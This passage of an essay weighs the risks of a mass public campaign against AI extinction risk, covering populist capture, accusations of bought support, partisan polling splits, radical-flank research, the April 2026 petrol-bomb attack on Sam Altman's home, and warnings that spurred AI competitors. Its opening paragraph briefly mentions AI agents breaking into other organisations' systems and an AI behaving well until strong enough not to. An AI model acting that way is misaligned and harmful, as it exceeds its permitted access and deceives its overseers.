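AI campaigners can now measure some of their progress too. When Leicht wrote his essay, AI agents had not yet broken into other organisations' systems on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. A movement could track whether such break-ins are becoming rarer, or how many companies admit outside evaluators. Both measures can mislead, since fewer reported incidents may only mean that companies report less, and an AI system might behave well until it was strong enough not to. They are still better than nothing, and specialists who quietly advise governments have the same difficulty telling whether they are succeeding.

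### Capture by more popular causes

Most people who dislike AI have reasons other than extinction risk, so a movement large enough to matter will have to draw on those other grievances. Leicht expects opposition to big business, worry about jobs or concern for the environment to take over the movement. These causes offer clearer demands and more obvious villains, and once they dominate, politicians can satisfy supporters without addressing the extinction risk that the founders cared about.

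The midterm campaign partly supported his view. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Extinction isn't on that list, and the ballot measures that voters passed were about data centres.

Groups with other priorities can also capture a campaign through its extinction message. Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, doesn't believe AI will exterminate humanity, but in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) he thinks the fear may help the movement against big tech, whose actual conduct he considers bad enough. If Merchant's allies did most of the organising, people would join because they feared extinction, but the campaign's demands would be about other issues.

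Senator Bernie Sanders is a better test than the campaign speeches, because he is America's best-known opponent of corporate power and has taken up the risk of extinction from AI. He met Soares and Yudkowsky in February 2026 and later introduced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction. Leicht thinks their wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, and that AI safety advocates influenced only the early wording. He calls the bill "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea" and gives it practically no chance of becoming law.

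Readers of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a LessWrong reply to Leicht's essay against pausing, disagreed about whether a popular moratorium would leave out measures that matter for preventing extinction, such as controls on chip exports. One reader found that Sanders's bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws to protect humanity from AI's dangers, including existential risks. In September Sanders also proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Blaze Media. So far he is the most prominent populist, and he has added extinction to his other causes instead of dropping it. But these are only proposals, and capture is more likely when legislators trade away clauses to get a bill passed.

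### Real support that looks bought

Leicht's last charge is that mass campaigns can make public concern less credible. A politician who receives a few thousand angry letters about AI cares less about those votes than about what the letters suggest about the public mood. If someone shows that a well-funded group organised the letters, they are much weaker evidence of that mood, and the politician may come to doubt every other sign of public concern. Leicht thinks the 2025 Senate vote went the way it did because the opposition looked genuine. He would prefer narrow organisations that each speak for one group of people, modelled on Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

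The accusation Leicht predicted came within days of Coxon's post. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, built on David Sacks's suspicions. It pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had published its story 18 minutes before the post, and that the first three people to share the post with comments were from AI policy groups. It then listed grants to such groups from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. The newsletter conceded that no document showed Tallinn directing anyone. One of the three people worked for Encode, for which the fund had recommended $516,000, so the accusation also extended to the kind of organisation Leicht prefers.

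Some industry money goes to AI safety campaigning, and the amount is likely to grow. *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* (McHugh, Politico) reports that large AI safety donors were urging Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, to run in 2028. Anthropic had given Public First $40 million. Politico's polling found that Americans don't much distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies, so voters may well see such a candidate as the industry's own.

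Opponents of AI safety campaigns also pay for influence. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the claim that the safety campaign was bought, but agrees that many well-funded groups do want the public to hear about AI risk. Since both sides have funding, dismissing every funded position would mean dismissing both.

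The charge seems to have done little damage in 2026. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a blog post by Zvi that is sympathetic to the safety movement, quotes Soares as saying that he used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. After the resignation, at least six representatives came to a meeting planned with one, and asked how much time was left. Polls also make the accusation hard to sustain, because a campaign can organise letters but can't choose who answers a representative survey. YouGov (2023) found that in April 2023, before the protests and the book tour, 46% of 20,810 adults were already very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

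Leicht could reply that this supports his argument, since the sympathy existed without organisers. But it had existed for three years without producing a federal law. One man's resignation was also enough for critics to accuse safety advocates of running an influence campaign, which shows they will make that accusation whether or not there is a movement.

### Liberals and conservatives move apart

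Polarisation may be the more serious danger, though Leicht says less about it. Between YouGov's 2023 and September 2026 polls, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points, while the share among conservatives hardly changed.

Other polls from the same weeks had mixed results. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found the widest split, over whether AI's risks are very serious. The Politico poll compared people by their 2024 vote. An Associated Press poll, which Common Dreams reported, asked about data centres.

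| Question | Left | Right | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | YouGov |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | Blaze Media |
| There is a significant risk that it will | 26% | 17% | Blaze Media |
| Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | Blaze Media |
| Limit new data centres | about 60% | about 60% | Common Dreams |

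The gap between left and right ranges from nothing to 24 points. People nearly certain of doom are equally common on both sides, and so are people who want fewer data centres. The split appears among those who are worried but not certain. Even on the right, slightly more people wanted a pause (44%) than continued development (40%). CBS News, polling that same week, concluded that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship", and a Clearer Thinking study found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern.

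AI isn't yet as partisan an issue as climate change, but climate change wasn't partisan at first either. In 1997, Gallup found that 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought global warming had already begun. By 2008, the figures were 76% and 41%. As with AI, most of the gap came from one side growing more worried while the other changed little. Liberals' worry about AI has been rising by about six points a year, roughly twice as fast as the Democrats' figure on warming rose, though two polls are too few to show a steady trend.

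In these numbers, many more people are worried than before and hardly anyone is less worried, but the campaign could still make it harder to pass a law. Democrats need Republican votes in the Senate, and each liberal who joins makes AI safety look a little more like a Democratic cause. That gives a Republican senator facing a primary a little more reason to stay away from it.

### Who caused the split?

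Research on climate change attributes public scepticism mainly to party leaders, but does not rule out that campaigners contributed. *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that scientific information had little effect on how worried people were, while politicians and advocacy groups had a large effect. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) examined whose statements Republicans reacted to and found signs of a backlash, in which Republicans grew more sceptical as news stories featured more Democrats calling for action.

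In the case of AI, activists were probably too few to shift the views of a fifth of the country's liberals. Transformer put attendance at a protest outside Anthropic in March 2026 at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Party leaders reach far more people. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Democrats were loudly demanding regulation in the week Coxon resigned. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* reports that congressional Republicans and friendly influencers soon repeated the message of Trump's "hoax" posts, settled on beating China as their main argument and blamed effective altruists for the alarm. The magazine itself wanted conservatives to take the danger seriously.

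Those posts can't explain much of the gap because they came in the same month as YouGov's second poll. A slower cause is that Republicans have been in power. Leicht argued in *AI & Jobs* in August 2025 that they would find it hard to turn against AI, since they needed technology executives' support and money and would be held responsible for whatever happened while they governed. Part of the gap may reflect views of technology in general. YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. In Britain, which has different parties, NatCen (2025) also found that people's left or right-wing views shape how they judge AI.

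Campaigners still have some influence over which leaders speak up. Soares and Yudkowsky talked to Sanders, and their book persuaded another progressive, the Democratic Representative Greg Casar. If Merkley and Stecula are right, each such success risks putting off some Republicans. Advocates have tried to avoid this by recruiting from both parties. The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI* describes the two men sharing a platform in September, and Public First backed both Republicans and Democrats in the midterms. Transformer quotes Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, as saying that the group has to avoid the climate movement's fate "at all costs".

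In one somewhat reassuring experiment, Battiston and colleagues showed people competing political messages about AI and jobs, and support for the most extreme petitions fell, which reduced polarisation. They suggest that AI may not divide people as earlier economic shocks did. However, they collected their data in late 2024 and tested messages about jobs, not extinction.

### The radical flank effect

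A movement's extreme wing can raise or lower public support for its moderate wing. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gave Transformer an example in which the extreme wing helped. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand home insulation. The public disliked the group and it declared that it had failed, but more moderate groups then made progress on the same issue.

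Two experiments suggest why this can happen. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested 2,772 participants in total, in one experiment on animal rights and one on the climate. Participants who read about a moderate group alongside a radical one supported the moderate group more than others did, although its description was the same, because it looked less radical by comparison. Radical tactics such as destroying property produced the effect, but radical demands did not. This counts against the hope that calling for a worldwide halt will make compulsory audits look modest.

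Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group. The effect was small, with overall support rising from about 50% to 53%. The study had no comparison group of people whom the protests had not reached.

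Disruptive protest can harm the groups that use it. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people read about protests of varying severity. Extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in most of them.

Violence can reduce support for a whole movement. Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) had a survey under way in Barcelona when riots broke out there in 2016, so they could compare people who answered before and after. Support for 15-M, a broad protest movement against austerity, fell by 12 percentage points. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of black protest in 1960s America, gives the largest historical estimate. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted 1.6 to 2.5 points towards the Democrats. Violent protests probably moved white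 voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans in 1968, which he estimates was enough to decide the presidential election.

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart, and he doubts that it can in the case of AI. Friends of the Earth had a name of its own long before Just Stop Oil existed. Few Americans could name an AI safety organisation, and the groups often share donors, staff and friends, which gives their opponents plenty of material. This seems right to me-

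### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that he had written online about human extinction from AI and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Police arrested two other people within 48 hours for shooting at the house, but they reportedly had no link to him.

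PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It had little to gain from an ambiguous answer, but the statement also matched its existing policy, which forbids members from doing anything illegal. PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, had also condemned violence the previous autumn, when OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made.

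Critics say that extinction rhetoric encourages such attacks. Someone who truly believes that a company is about to kill eight billion people may decide that burning down a house is the lesser evil. A few campaigners have come close to saying so. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said that burning down the laboratories was a proper reaction to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down.

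Defenders answer that climate activists have spoken of catastrophe for decades without a wave of attacks on oil executives. They add that people can hate companies without fearing extinction. Many people treated Luigi Mangione as a hero after police charged him with killing the head of a health insurer in 2024, and the online cheering for the attack on Altman came mostly from outside the AI safety movement, whose members quickly condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that the danger came from sounding an alarm before building a movement in which frightened people could do something useful.

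One attack can't settle whether a mass campaign does harm, and the climate comparison is weaker than it looks. Climate change is slow and millions of companies contribute to it, whereas people who fear superintelligence may expect it within a few years and can name the executives responsible. A message can also lead to killings even if it is harmless to nearly everyone who hears it. If 17% of American adults think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, that is about 45 million people. If only one in ten million of them turned violent each year, there would be four or five attacks annually. The attackers would be too few for any poll to detect, but enough to frighten every executive in the industry.

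Campaigners can reduce the risk of violence without hiding what they believe. By their own argument, the danger comes from whoever builds superintelligence first. Violence against one executive would therefore fail, because a rival would carry on, and only a binding agreement would stop every developer.

### Warnings that attract competitors

People who hear that a machine could be powerful enough to end the world may decide to build it themselves. Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In early 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and praised the same book. That May he told Musk by email that if nobody could stop AI, it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first. They launched OpenAI in December.

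Concern about AI risk has helped to build AI companies in ways that go beyond one book. The investor Peter Thiel, who also funded Yudkowsky's institute, met the founders of DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became an early backer. People who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. In 2023 Altman said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AGI. The researcher Daniel Filan, quoted in Transformer, compared the field to a world in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

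The race might well have started without the warnings. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book appeared, and large technology companies were already paying attention to the rapid progress in machine learning. The warnings probably had more influence on who took part, and perhaps when, than on whether anyone did.

These warnings also reached their most consequential readers through small circles of donors, founders and investors. The best-known warning that started an arms race was a private letter, in which Einstein told President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States built one, while Germany never came close. Private advice to powerful people therefore carries at least as much of this danger as a public campaign, because, unlike ordinary voters, they have the means to join the race.

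A mass campaign may do harm if it frightens a government into deciding that it has to win the AI race. While Trump was dismissing the warnings in September 2026, the Pentagon proclaimed itself an "AI-first" department, The American Conservative reports. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". Singer thinks that position may change once Chinese companies see similar dangers in their own models. But neither government needed a protest to learn that AI was powerful, and by then companies were already spending as much on AI as they could raise.

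The same warnings also drive some people away from the work. Shortly after Coxon left Anthropic, Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. He wrote that he had enjoyed the job but thought AI was already progressing too fast.
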